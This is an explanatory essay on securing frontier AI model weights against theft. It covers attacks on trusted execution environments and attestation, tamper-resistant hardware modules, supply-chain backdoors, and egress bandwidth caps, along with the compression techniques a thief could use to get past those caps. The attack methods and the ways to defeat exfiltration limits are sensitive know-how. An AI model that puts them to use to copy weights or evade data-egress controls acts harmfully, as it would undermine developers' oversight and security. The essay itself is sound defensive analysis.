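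The second attack, which *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presented in May, extracts the secret seed used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. It exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the chip's security processor, then reads the seed through a flaw in the controller for the chip's fuses, which store permanent data.

AMD gives a processor a new attestation key with each firmware update, which would normally make a stolen key obsolete. But someone with the seed could presumably calculate the new key too, and make an old, vulnerable machine appear up to date. A key service can prevent this by refusing all Milan processors, but only once the developer knows about the attack.

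These results matter most for remote intruders, because guards and locked doors can keep someone from installing an interposer but can't stop a software attack.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop an attacker with an interposer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, but Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to fix an attack that uses duplicate memory addresses.

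Even a manufacturer that wanted to fix existing servers could do little. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through an update because the encryption engine is part of the hardware. Sakurai does not expect a robust hardware fix soon.

AMD has occasionally fixed attacks that its threat model excludes. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes for an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence and still places the attack outside the threat model.

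The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings and wants to reassure its customers. It is much less suitable for a developer sending weights to a customer it doesn't trust, because that customer has the access the manufacturers exclude.

### What the accelerator leaves readable

A thief who cannot forge an attestation can still attack a legitimate server at step 6, once the weights are in use. Jain and colleagues, who concluded that NVIDIA's protected mode leaves accelerator memory unencrypted, describe three places to attack from: another machine or virtual machine on the same management network, another customer's accelerator that shares the same high-speed links, and the hardware itself, where an attacker can attach a probe.

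Protected mode blocks many of these attempts, but Jain and colleagues write that most deployments don't use it, partly because it adds roughly 10–20% to response times. They propose scrambling the layout of the weights in memory, which is meant only to make theft more expensive.

Gu and colleagues found that protected mode encrypts the commands between the main processor and an NVIDIA accelerator, but not the data that organises the command queue. An attacker can find this data by searching memory for a table whose first entry is the table's own address. The data doesn't reveal the weights, but the attacker can use it to learn more about what the accelerator is doing.

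Unencrypted links between accelerators are another weak point. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the data on these links, and adds that equipment for decoding NVIDIA's proprietary links may be hard to get. That should stop a casual attacker, but the TEE.fail team carried out its attack with outdated analysers that weren't designed for the job.

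A compromised main processor can also weaken the security of an intact accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell accelerators depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who defeats that TEE may therefore reach the weights without opening the accelerator.

### A connection to the wrong machine

The key service also has to identify the machine it is connected to. In TLS, the protocol for secure internet connections, the server normally presents a certificate for its name. "Attested TLS" adds evidence that the server is a genuine TEE running particular software.

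Some versions replace the certificate with this evidence. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), Sardar, Moustafa and Aura show that an attacker can then divert the connection to a different server. If both servers run the same approved software, the client cannot tell from the evidence that it has reached the wrong one. The attacker could choose a server with an interposer attached.

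SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported in July 2026 that researchers had tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which the client checks a legitimate server but ends up encrypting its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

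Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of constructing the protocol, not attestation itself or the hardware, and objects to headlines saying that the core of confidential computing is broken. Anjuna sells confidential computing, so it has an interest in this reading, but the details mostly support it. Sakurai argues that a relay attack on a well-designed version of the protocol also requires a private key from inside the TEE, which an attacker could get through a physical attack.

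A better protocol can remove part of the problem. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to the current connection and checks the server's identity separately. Step 5 of the Weight Custody Manifest has a related safeguard, since a relay that only forwards messages cannot decrypt a key encrypted for another recipient.

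Neither measure helps if the attacker's machine can pass as the intended one. The key service must check the machine's identity as well as its software, and be able to trust the secret that proves that identity.

### Separate keys and revocation

If every device has its own attestation key, the manufacturer can revoke a stolen key without disabling the other servers, which limits what a thief can do with that key. Encrypting each server's copy of the weights differently adds little protection, because a thief who decrypts one copy has the weights.

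Revocation works only after someone notices the theft. The TEE.fail researchers made the theft easy to notice by running a public bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel announced the research on 28 October 2025, and in a later notice asked everyone who checks attestations to download a revocation list issued after 9 November. Intel also warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the bot uses an old copy of the list and will continue to accept the fakes.

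A weight thief would have no reason to publish anything and would need only one successful request for the decryption key, so they could finish long before a 12-day response. The owner of several servers could also extract a new key from another processor after losing the first.

The Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. This can stop an honest server from obtaining the key the next time it starts, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

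### Proving where a machine is

Forged attestations would be less useful if the key service accepted only machines in known, guarded buildings, but ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. Flashbots, which works on blockchain infrastructure, notes that an attestation from a garage looks identical to one from a large cloud provider's data centre. The Ritual developer similarly notes that anyone with suitable hardware could run Google's published firmware in a basement.

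Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, adds a register of approved machines:

1. The organisation that runs the data centre reads the unique number of each processor and signs a certificate for it.
2. When a server asks for a key, the key service makes the usual attestation checks.
3. It then compares the processor's number in the attestation with the number in the organisation's certificate, and refuses the request if they differ.

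This stops a thief who has taken an attestation key from a processor that is not on the register, because the manufacturer's certificate links the key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The organisation can also remove a machine from the register without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Alternatives include a similar scheme from Intel for its own processors and special attestation keys that AMD can issue to registered cloud companies. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking a server to a data centre through a separate security module. Sakurai reports that this takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that attackers can target. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to inspect individual machines, which is slow but doesn't depend solely on the owner's word.

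According to the Ritual developer, Microsoft's Azure provides a signature showing that a protected virtual machine runs in its cloud. Google did not do this for its comparable machines when the essay appeared, though work on it had reportedly begun. Amazon signs attestations for its Nitro system, but Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it gives little protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

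A strict list reduces *N* from the number of approved processors in the world to the number of machines on the list. This is probably the most useful of the cheap remedies, and a developer running its own data centre has little reason not to adopt it. Chuang and colleagues recommend it, and the Ritual developer found that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks already had such restrictions or added them.

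The list still assumes that nobody attacks the listed machines. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's servers, including through bad management or tampering before delivery. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, so the protection depends on guards, cameras and trustworthy staff. A sealed enclosure could make it harder to fit an interposer.

A government might be able to bypass the guards. The Ritual developer speculates that chipmakers keep their processors' root secrets and that a state could legally compel them to hand these over. If so, the state could forge an attestation for a listed machine without going near it. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a developer trying to prevent any theft has to consider it.

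### When the customer is on the list

Location checks help least on a customer's own premises, because the developer has already approved the customer's server at that location. If the customer attaches an interposer, the server is still in the approved building and still has the approved attestation key, so it still passes the check.

This is a problem for OPAQUE's claim that its standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, "protects the model from the customer". The standard can protect the model if the customer tries to copy the encrypted file to an unapproved machine, changes the software, or asks for the key after the developer has withdrawn access. Its main limit, Pogorelec explains, is that a valid signature looks the same whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and does not claim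 to have solved the problem.

The evidence that the system works is also preliminary. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those tests show that the parts can communicate, but none included an attack by a hostile owner.

The public demonstration proves even less about hardware, because it runs the key service and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its test suite has 91 checks of the protocol's logic but skips verifying accelerator signatures. A developer would need to test the machines it planned to use.

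This may be enough for a routine model, since the standard makes accidental or casual copying much harder. But it cannot completely prevent theft of a frontier model kept on the premises of someone willing to open the server.

### Dividing the model among 72 accelerators

If a developer divided Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes equally among 72 accelerators, each would hold about 22 gigabytes. A thief who broke into one would get 1.4% of the model.

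Extracting all 72 parts at $50,000 each would cost $3.6 million on top of the discovery cost, as in the earlier example. Failures can make this more expensive. If each extraction has a 99% chance of success and a failure destroys the accelerator, the chance of getting all 72 parts from one rack is only 48%. But another rack running the same model has the same parts, so a thief with access to both can get the missing parts from the second rack.

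The thief may not need every part, either. The accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, so someone who recorded a missing part's inputs and outputs could try to train a replacement. That should be much easier than copying the whole model through its public answers.

The $3.6 million figure also assumes that the thief attacks the accelerators one by one. If the key service relies on the server's main processor to attest to the whole machine, a thief with one stolen attestation key can impersonate an approved server with 72 accelerators and request the keys to all 72 parts. The thief then pays only to extract that one attestation key. Even if this cost $50,000, it would be 1.4% of $3.6 million, and the equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000.

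The thief would also need convincing statements from 72 accelerators. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with a statement from another computer, so a thief might rent real accelerators and collect their statements. Nobody has demonstrated this for a full rack, and newer systems may make it harder.

To preserve the benefit of dividing the model, the key service would have to encrypt the key for each part so that only one particular accelerator could decrypt it. The main processor would pass the encrypted key on without being able to read it. Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to work in roughly this way, receiving encrypted data and decrypting it only inside the chip.

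The key service would also have to record which part it gave each accelerator. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen accelerator identity could request all 72 parts. With both measures, the thief would again need to extract secrets from 72 approved accelerators, unless the accelerators shared a flaw or someone at the factory had kept copies of their identity keys.

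## Could tamper-resistant hardware keep weights safe from a state?

Commercial TEEs fail against an attacker who can attach a cheap circuit board to the memory bus. A developer whose hardware may end up in a state's possession would therefore have to protect it against physical tampering as well as software attacks. Banks have done this for decades with the small computers that protect their cryptographic keys. But a frontier model needs much larger and hotter hardware, and a state may have attack methods unknown outside its own laboratories.

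### How a hardware security module protects a key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed computer that creates and stores keys and uses them on behalf of other machines. *Hardware Security Module* (Sommerhalder, 2023) lists payment systems, internet encryption and certificate management as typical uses. For example, when a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the bank can send the encrypted PIN to an HSM. The HSM decrypts it, checks it and returns yes or no, so the bank's other computers never hold the key.

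Inside the case, a fine conducting track winds back and forth around the electronics to form a mesh. Petrie and Aarne explain that a circuit can monitor the mesh's resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold an electric charge). If a drill cuts or shifts the track, the reading changes and the module erases its keys.

Other sensors can detect attacks that leave the mesh intact, including those that use radiation, lasers, voltage glitches or sudden changes in temperature. Cold helps a thief because frozen memory keeps its contents for longer after losing power. A battery keeps the sensors running while the module is unplugged.

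The module also accepts only a short list of commands. Another computer can use it to sign a message or check a PIN, but no command should return a key in readable form. An intruder who takes over the bank's servers can misuse the module during the intrusion but should not be able to obtain the keys.

The drawback of erasure is that a false alarm or a fire also destroys the keys. Sommerhalder writes that companies typically keep two or three identical devices in different places, and that some systems can back up their secrets to USB drives, hard disks or smartcards. A thief will prefer a badly guarded backup to a sealed module. A model developer would face the same problem, because it would need a master copy of the weights to refill any module that had erased itself.

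### What the highest certificates require

The American standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The top two differ mainly in how much of the module the sensors must cover:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the device | A strong case or hard resin, with erasure when someone opens a cover or door | A sensing envelope around the whole module, with erasure after penetration from any direction |
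| Abnormal temperature or voltage | Either sensors that react, or tests showing that the module fails safely | Sensors that shut the module down or erase its secrets |
| Deliberately induced errors | No specific protection | Protection against fault injection |
| Operators | The module checks each operator's identity | The module requires more than one proof of identity |

Level 4 is meant for places without other physical protection, but Gekker and colleagues point out that the standard's designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. A certificate shows that a laboratory checked the module against the standard's requirements, not how much an attacker with a billion dollars would have to spend to break it. Sommerhalder notes that it also covers only the device, not how well its owner manages the keys.

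In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate because the manufacturers publish little about their tamper protection.

### How researchers got keys out of an IBM 4758

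Keys can also leak while the enclosure works as designed. IBM's 4758 module had earned Level 4 under an earlier version of the standard. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, obtained keys from one running IBM's banking software without opening the module.

The valuable keys were too long to guess. But the software also allowed an operator with the right permission to create shorter keys of 56 bits, so the researchers started with those:

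1. They had the module create thousands of short keys and encrypt the same known block of data with each one.
2. They took the results away and used a $995 circuit board to try possible keys until one of them produced a matching result.
3. The software accepted long keys built from weak parts. The researchers could therefore give the module an export key whose value they were able to discover.
4. They told the module to encrypt its valuable keys with that export key and hand them over, which it did.

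Having many short keys made the search much faster. With 16,384 keys, for instance, each guess is 16,384 times as likely to match one as it would be with a single key. The attack took less than half an hour of access to the module and about two days of searching. IBM later corrected the software.

The harm came from the sequence of commands, each of which was legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues describe the same danger for AI accelerators, where a hostile server could combine permitted operations to leak the weights. They call this a composition attack and suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, either singly or together.

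### A module built for weights

Gekker and colleagues want to extend the HSM from keys to whole models. Their secure weight module would store the weights and do all the model's arithmetic inside one sealed boundary. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. They propose building it from the following parts:

- **A write-once weight store.** The developer loads the weights once, into memory separate from the area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs.
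- **Circuits that only run models.** The chip has a small set of instructions for inference, meaning running a trained model, and none for general tasks such as copying memory.
- **Fixed data paths.** The wiring lets the arithmetic use the weights but gives them no route into the area that holds outputs. The design also controls when each part may use the shared connections, so that timing reveals nothing.
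- **An independent monitor.** A separate circuit continuously checks that the chip is performing only valid operations, and raises a fault if it is not.
- **A minimal interface.** Users send inputs and receive outputs, with few other commands or none.

The small instruction set would give an attacker much less scope for a sequence like Bond and Clayton's. It could also make formal verification possible, meaning a mathematical proof that the design has certain properties. Gekker and colleagues think this is probably impractical for ordinary processors, with their billions of transistors and complicated internal workings.

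Permitted outputs can still help someone train an imitation of the model, which the authors consider an unsolved problem. They note that cryptographers spent decades working out which HSM commands are safe, and that nobody has done comparable work for AI models.

The write-once store cannot be erased in an emergency. If it held unencrypted weights, a thief could cut the power, open the module and scan the store. The module would therefore have to store the weights encrypted, keep the key in erasable memory, and decrypt the weights as fast as the arithmetic units use them.

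Some companies already make chips for a single model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that Taalas permanently builds a model's weights into the transistors of its chips, which produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. This suggests that a chip without general-purpose functions can be very fast, but not that it can keep its weights secret. Weights in fixed circuits have the same problem as weights in any other store that cannot be erased.

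Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work had begun when their agenda appeared in July 2026, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2030. The SL5 task force wants its protections available by 2028 or 2029, so only the faster half of that range clearly meets the target. The estimate is hard to check because the agenda cites Sommerhalder's chapter for it, but the chapter contains no such figure. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module, including the accelerator, to be several years from production.

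They also suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. A developer could make up a 10% loss with about 11% more accelerators, which is expensive but affordable for its most dangerous model. They expect the new accelerator to be the main bottleneck and the security features to cost less. A specialised chip that arrived a generation late could easily be more than 10% slower than the best ordinary accelerator of its day.

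### Heat, speed and repairs

A hardware security module (HSM) performs small calculations on short keys and uses little power, so its maker can encase it in resin. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A rack of 72 such chips would have to shed more than 86 kilowatts, and every path for that heat would cross the boundary meant to keep tools out.

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to cool a chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A designer could place the sensing layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Air cooling needs openings, which the designer could fill with metal-coated foam so that a probe has no straight path in. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no pipe would run from the outside to the chip.

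Heat also makes tampering harder to detect. An accelerator warms up quickly in normal use when it goes from idle to full power, so the module can't be set to respond to every rapid temperature change as an attack. A looser alarm threshold lets an attacker change the temperature more without setting off the alarm, but a strict one would make the module erase a working model by mistake.

Bandwidth is also a reason to put an accelerator's memory inside the enclosure. A designer who left it outside would have to encrypt more than three times as much traffic, because an H100 reads its own memory at about 3 terabytes a second but exchanges only about 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators.

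The module must erase the GPU's memory after an intrusion. At 3 terabytes a second, overwriting an H100's 80 gigabytes takes about 27 milliseconds. Even at 1,200 watts, this uses only about 32 joules, which capacitors inside the enclosure could supply. But the memory and its controller have to keep working until the overwrite finishes, and an attacker would try to disable them first. An HSM has to erase only a few keys, which takes far less time.

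Repairs are the other obstacle. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody could reopen after the manufacturer closed it. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 97% chance of losing at least one. The manufacturer could include spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. With 80 accelerators, at least 72 would survive the year about 98% of the time. Spares work best where every accelerator connects through central switches. In a grid, like the one that links Google's AI chips, a dead accelerator also interrupts traffic between the others.

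A smaller enclosure around each accelerator is easier to replace, and a breach of one exposes only part of the model. But the designer then has to encrypt every link between enclosures and tailor the protection to each type of chip.

### Enclosures that serve as their own key

A module with a battery and an alarm has to notice the attack in time. Some researchers have instead built enclosures that make the key disappear as a direct result of the damage. They use the same principle as the chip fingerprints that bind weights to one device, but take the fingerprint from the wall of the enclosure:

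1. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures the capacitance at many points in the mesh, which gives a pattern unique to that device.
2. An error-correcting calculation removes small changes caused by temperature or age.
3. The device turns the corrected pattern into a key and uses it to decrypt its software or stored secrets.

Drilling through the wall while the power is off changes the pattern, so the device can no longer calculate the key. The key does not exist until the device starts, so the device needs no battery to protect it during shipping or storage.

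Error correction limits this protection. If it can repair ten altered measurements and a very fine hole alters only five, the device will still produce the right key. A designer can allow fewer errors, but then a hot day might alter enough measurements to lock the owner out.

The enclosure also protects less once the device is running, because the key has by then passed through ordinary wires and circuits, where an attacker might read it with a laser or a fine probe. Petrie and Aarne note that measuring the fingerprint may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore combine the enclosure with active monitoring after startup. They also identify weak points inside an accelerator's package, including the separate memory chips and the layer of silicon that connects them to the processor.

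One of O'Gara's co-authors, Vincent Immler, helped develop these enclosures. In 2019 he and his colleagues reported results from 115 covers made of flexible circuit board, including results from physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for physical security comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The results are encouraging for a cheap cover without a battery, but Level 3 is below the security of the best HSMs, and Petrie and Aarne think a state can open even those.

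Another design fills the case with radio waves and detects tampering from changes in their echoes. In 2022 German researchers tested it on servers and, under ideal conditions, detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick inserted 16 millimetres into the case. The design suits large machines because it doesn't need a mesh around every part. Petrie and Aarne caution that the tests used only metal probes. A glass or plastic tool would probably disturb the waves less, and the fans and changing temperatures of a working server add noise.

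These tests involved circuit-board covers and ordinary server cases. Enclosures for AI accelerators are at an earlier stage. IFP, an American think tank, proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a checking processor to AI chips, much like flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne list a tamper-evident enclosure among the projects that still need funding and development. Even a successful prototype of a tamper-evident enclosure would be better suited to treaty inspections than to protecting weights.

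### Every place where the weights are readable

Manufacturers often give the strongest physical protection to the small part of a chip that stores its keys. Thiergart and colleagues consider this insufficient for SL5, and their draft requires tamper protection everywhere confidential data exists in readable form, including the accelerator's arithmetic units and memory. A thief who can read the weights as they enter a multiplier does not need the key.

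The draft makes tamper protection more manageable by reducing the number of places that need it. Weights should arrive encrypted, and the accelerator should decrypt them only after it has blocked the server's access to its memory. The accelerator should encrypt the weights again before they leave, and encrypt its traffic with other accelerators. If this works, readable weights never reach the main processor, its memory or the cables, so the tamper protection can concentrate on the accelerator.

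The draft calls for tamper detection and mentions erasure as one possible response, but leaves the choice to each company's assessment of the risk. It does not prescribe a particular enclosure or set a minimum time or cost for an attack, so two companies could both claim to meet the requirement with very different levels of protection.

An unopened enclosure can still give off electromagnetic signals that reveal something about the calculations inside. For systems that process the most sensitive models, Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. Shielding is an old and well-understood technique that works without the accelerator maker's help, while almost everything else in the draft's tamper protection has to be part of the chip before production starts.

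Thiergart and colleagues apply FIPS 140-3 only to the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, which must meet at least Level 3. They leave open whether that is enough against a highly capable state, or whether companies need equipment certified by America's National Security Agency (NSA), which normally only the government and its contractors can obtain.

### Hardware altered before delivery

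All these defences depend on the device being sound when its manufacturer sealed it. If someone at the factory had added a circuit that copies weights into a hidden area of memory, nobody would need to drill into the enclosure later, so the sensors would have nothing to detect. A key based on the enclosure's structure would not help either, because the first measurement would record the altered device as normal. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass every other security mechanism.

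Sealing the device at the factory helps protect it from people who handle it afterwards, because the enclosure can reveal or defeat tampering in a warehouse or on a lorry. An attacker could still compromise the chip's designers, the factory or the firm that assembles the package.

The SL5 draft relies partly on inspection to find counterfeit or altered parts. Companies would examine critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These methods can find a counterfeit chip or an extra component on a circuit board, but a few changed transistors on a chip with 80 billion are much harder to see.

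Under the draft, companies would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A backdoored chip could pass all of these tests, because its maker would want it to behave normally until it received a secret signal. If the signal were a particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion random numbers a second for a year would have a 0.2% chance of finding it.

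Inspectors can learn more by taking a chip apart, photographing it layer by layer and comparing the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip, so they can't inspect the chips they install this way. If the alteration is in the factory's master pattern, every chip has it, and one careful examination could be enough to find it. If the attacker altered only one chip in a large batch, a sample will probably miss it, as in the earlier example of treaty inspections. The comparison would also miss an alteration by one of the designers, because it would appear in both the chip and the design.

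Buying parts from different suppliers can help, depending on how the developer connects them. Thiergart and colleagues place two encryption devices from different manufacturers one after the other between buildings, following an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two", so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. If each device had an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both did would be 1%. That chance would be higher if the two manufacturers shared a chip factory or software.

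Accelerators do not combine in this way, because each one has to read the weights it uses. If a developer ran complete copies of a model on two brands, each with an independent 10% chance of a backdoor, the chance that at least one could leak the model would rise to 19%. Running the same calculation on both brands and comparing the answers can expose a chip that falsifies results, but a chip that copies the weights can still give correct answers. Dividing one model between the brands would limit a single backdoor to part of the model.

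Using different suppliers helps most with the equipment around the accelerators, such as encryptors and monitors, because a second device can block what the first lets through. An attacker who copies the weights through a backdoor in a chip still has to get the copy past this equipment and out of the building.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that some parts may not have several suppliers. A company can instead have a critical component custom-made, or buy from manufacturers on an approved list. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme vets chip factories, but private companies can normally use it only for government contracts.

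### What could count as evidence against secret methods?

Confidence in a security device usually comes from letting many people attack it for years. This works less well when the attacker is a state that keeps its successes secret. No one has publicly broken the leading HSMs, but that is equally consistent with nobody being able to open them and with successful attackers keeping quiet. Commercial testers cannot settle which is true, because Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states.

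As noted earlier, proving a very low risk through repeated testing would also take a great many trials. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods the testers used, and a state with a different method might succeed on its first try.

Governments know more about tampering than companies do. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says the US government has withheld some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, and proposes licensing or releasing the relevant parts to industry. It also proposes that a government agency maintain laboratories for attacking AI hardware, and that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly exercises using state techniques that commercial testers can't reproduce.

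This would be much better evidence than a certificate. But an intelligence agency that knew how to open a module might keep the method secret, especially if rival states used similar modules. The results could also be secret, so the developer would get a verdict it could not check. And the agencies can test only the attacks they know, while a rival may know others.

Testers can partly get around this problem by assuming the attacker has already beaten some defences and checking whether the rest hold. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving teams that imitate top states insider passwords, physical access and full knowledge of the design. For a sealed module, testers could attack one unit with its mesh disabled, then another whose firmware signing key they have. If the weights stay safe in both tests, a secret method of defeating just one of those defences is not enough to steal them. The tests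 do not rule out theft by an attacker who can defeat both.

Formal verification complements testing because a proof covers every possible sequence of commands, including ones no tester has thought of. It might have exposed the flaw in the IBM 4758's software if somebody had stated the right property to prove. But a proof about the design cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed, or that no laser or probe can make it behave differently.

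Showing that an enclosure delays an attacker is easier than showing that it will never open. The SL5 draft builds on American rules for secret facilities, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material inside is stored. An enclosure in such a building has to hold out until the guards arrive, and well-equipped testers could check that directly. A module in an enemy's laboratory might have to hold out for years against people who can practise on other copies first, and no available test comes close to showing that it would.

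## Can weights be stopped from leaving after a machine has been compromised?

A thief who gets past a server's enclosure and software can read the weights, but still has to get them out of the building. Brundage argues that their size makes this difficult. A terabyte of weights is as much data as the text of a million long novels, while the answer to a user's question is usually a few kilobytes. A developer can therefore cap the data that leaves each day at a level that lets answers through but makes copying the weights very slow.

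Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* examined in detail the idea of capping how much data can leave. Its author estimated a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply keep the weights in unless the attacker got past physical security, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an intruder with deep access would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

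### SL5's weight enclaves

In the SL5 draft, the cap is the last line of defence. Thiergart and colleagues divide a company's isolated network into two parts. Systems that need the weights themselves to train, run or study the model go into "weight enclaves", which run only code that the company has tested and signed. Everything else, including most research experiments, stays outside.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits the rate of outgoing data, because an intruder could change a software limit but cannot make a link run faster than its electronics allow. The draft leaves the limit to each company, which should base it on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. For example, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day is about 93 kilobits a second. That is enough for about 250 million tokens of text a day, or 250,000 for each of 1,000 researchers.

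Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use less of the allowance for outgoing data. The company can remove the model's reasoning before an answer leaves, or combine many results into one inside the enclave. The model can also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out.

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a company wants to move more data than the cap allows, such as a finished model for a second site, its staff must carry it on encrypted physical media. This makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one delivery a day, but they accept that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. They are still asking for evidence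 on whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand attacks by a state.

### How long would a theft take?

The time depends on three quantities:

days to theft = file size ÷ (compression factor × data the thief can send per day)

Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the thief can send out 1 gigabyte a day unnoticed. The table also shows the thief's chance of finishing if the developer has a fixed chance of discovering the theft each day.

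| Compression | Data to send | Time | Chance of finishing, 0.1% daily risk of discovery | Chance of finishing, 1% daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 2,000 days | 14% | Almost 0% |
| 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 125 days | 88% | 28% |
| 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 20 days | 98% | 82% |

An uncompressed model would probably be obsolete before the thief had all of it, but 100-fold compression shortens the theft to less than three weeks.

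A low enough cap on outgoing data can prevent theft as well as delay it. If the total data that leaves during the model's protected life is less than the smallest useful copy, the thief cannot finish, even if nobody notices the attack. Protecting the 2-terabyte model for a year would require a cap below 342 megabytes a day if the thief can compress the model 16-fold, or 55 megabytes a day if the thief can compress it 100-fold. A developer that knows how far a thief can compress the model can use simple arithmetic to check whether the cap completely prevents theft by this one route.

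Any estimate of how long a theft would take has to include every copy of the model. If a company had ten enclaves with the same cap on outgoing data, a thief inside all of them could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish ten times sooner. Replacing the model with a new version may not force the thief to start over, because the parts already stolen could still be useful if the developer made the new version by training the old one further.

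### How small can a thief make the model?

Companies compress models for everyday use, but they need the compressed version to run fast and well. A thief needs only a file from which to rebuild the model later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this helps:

1. They divided each layer's weights into small groups.
2. They replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so the file had to store only the list and the position of each match.
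3. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times.
4. To recover the model, they rebuilt the approximate weights and trained them further.

They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%, and also checked how well each model predicted text from the web. These are the exam scores for two models that originally used 16 bits per weight:

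| Model | Further training | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
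| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 16-fold compression comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, where the actual compression is about 14-fold. The compressed model lost only 1.6 points on the exam but became noticeably worse at predicting web text. The further training used roughly 0.01% as much data as the original training. A model compressed to the same file size with a leading method designed for everyday use scored no better than guessing.

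The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. It received only a twentieth as much further training, so the loss does not prove that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress, because the errors in their weights were smaller.

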